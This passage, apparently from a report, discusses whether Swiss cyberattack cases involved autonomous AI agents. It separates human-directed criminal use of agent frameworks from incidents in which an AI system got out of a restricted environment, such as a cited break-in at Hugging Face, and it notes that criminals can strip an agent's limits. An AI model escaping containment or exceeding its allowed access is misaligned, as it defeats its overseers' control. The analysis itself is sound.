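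No Swiss source suggests that anything similar happened in the cases the NCSC confirmed. It wrote that attackers "used" the frameworks. According to ThreatRoundup, the FBI's December announcement also described people choosing the targets and supervising the agents.

Some international lists combine deliberate attacks with cases in which an AI system got out of a restricted environment. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven cases between November 2025 and August 2026, including both kinds. Such a list can show a company what agents are capable of, but adding the Swiss cases to it would not show how quickly criminals are adopting agents. The two kinds of incident also need different remedies. Better limits on what an agent may do could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but a criminal with a copy of ARTEX can remove such limits.
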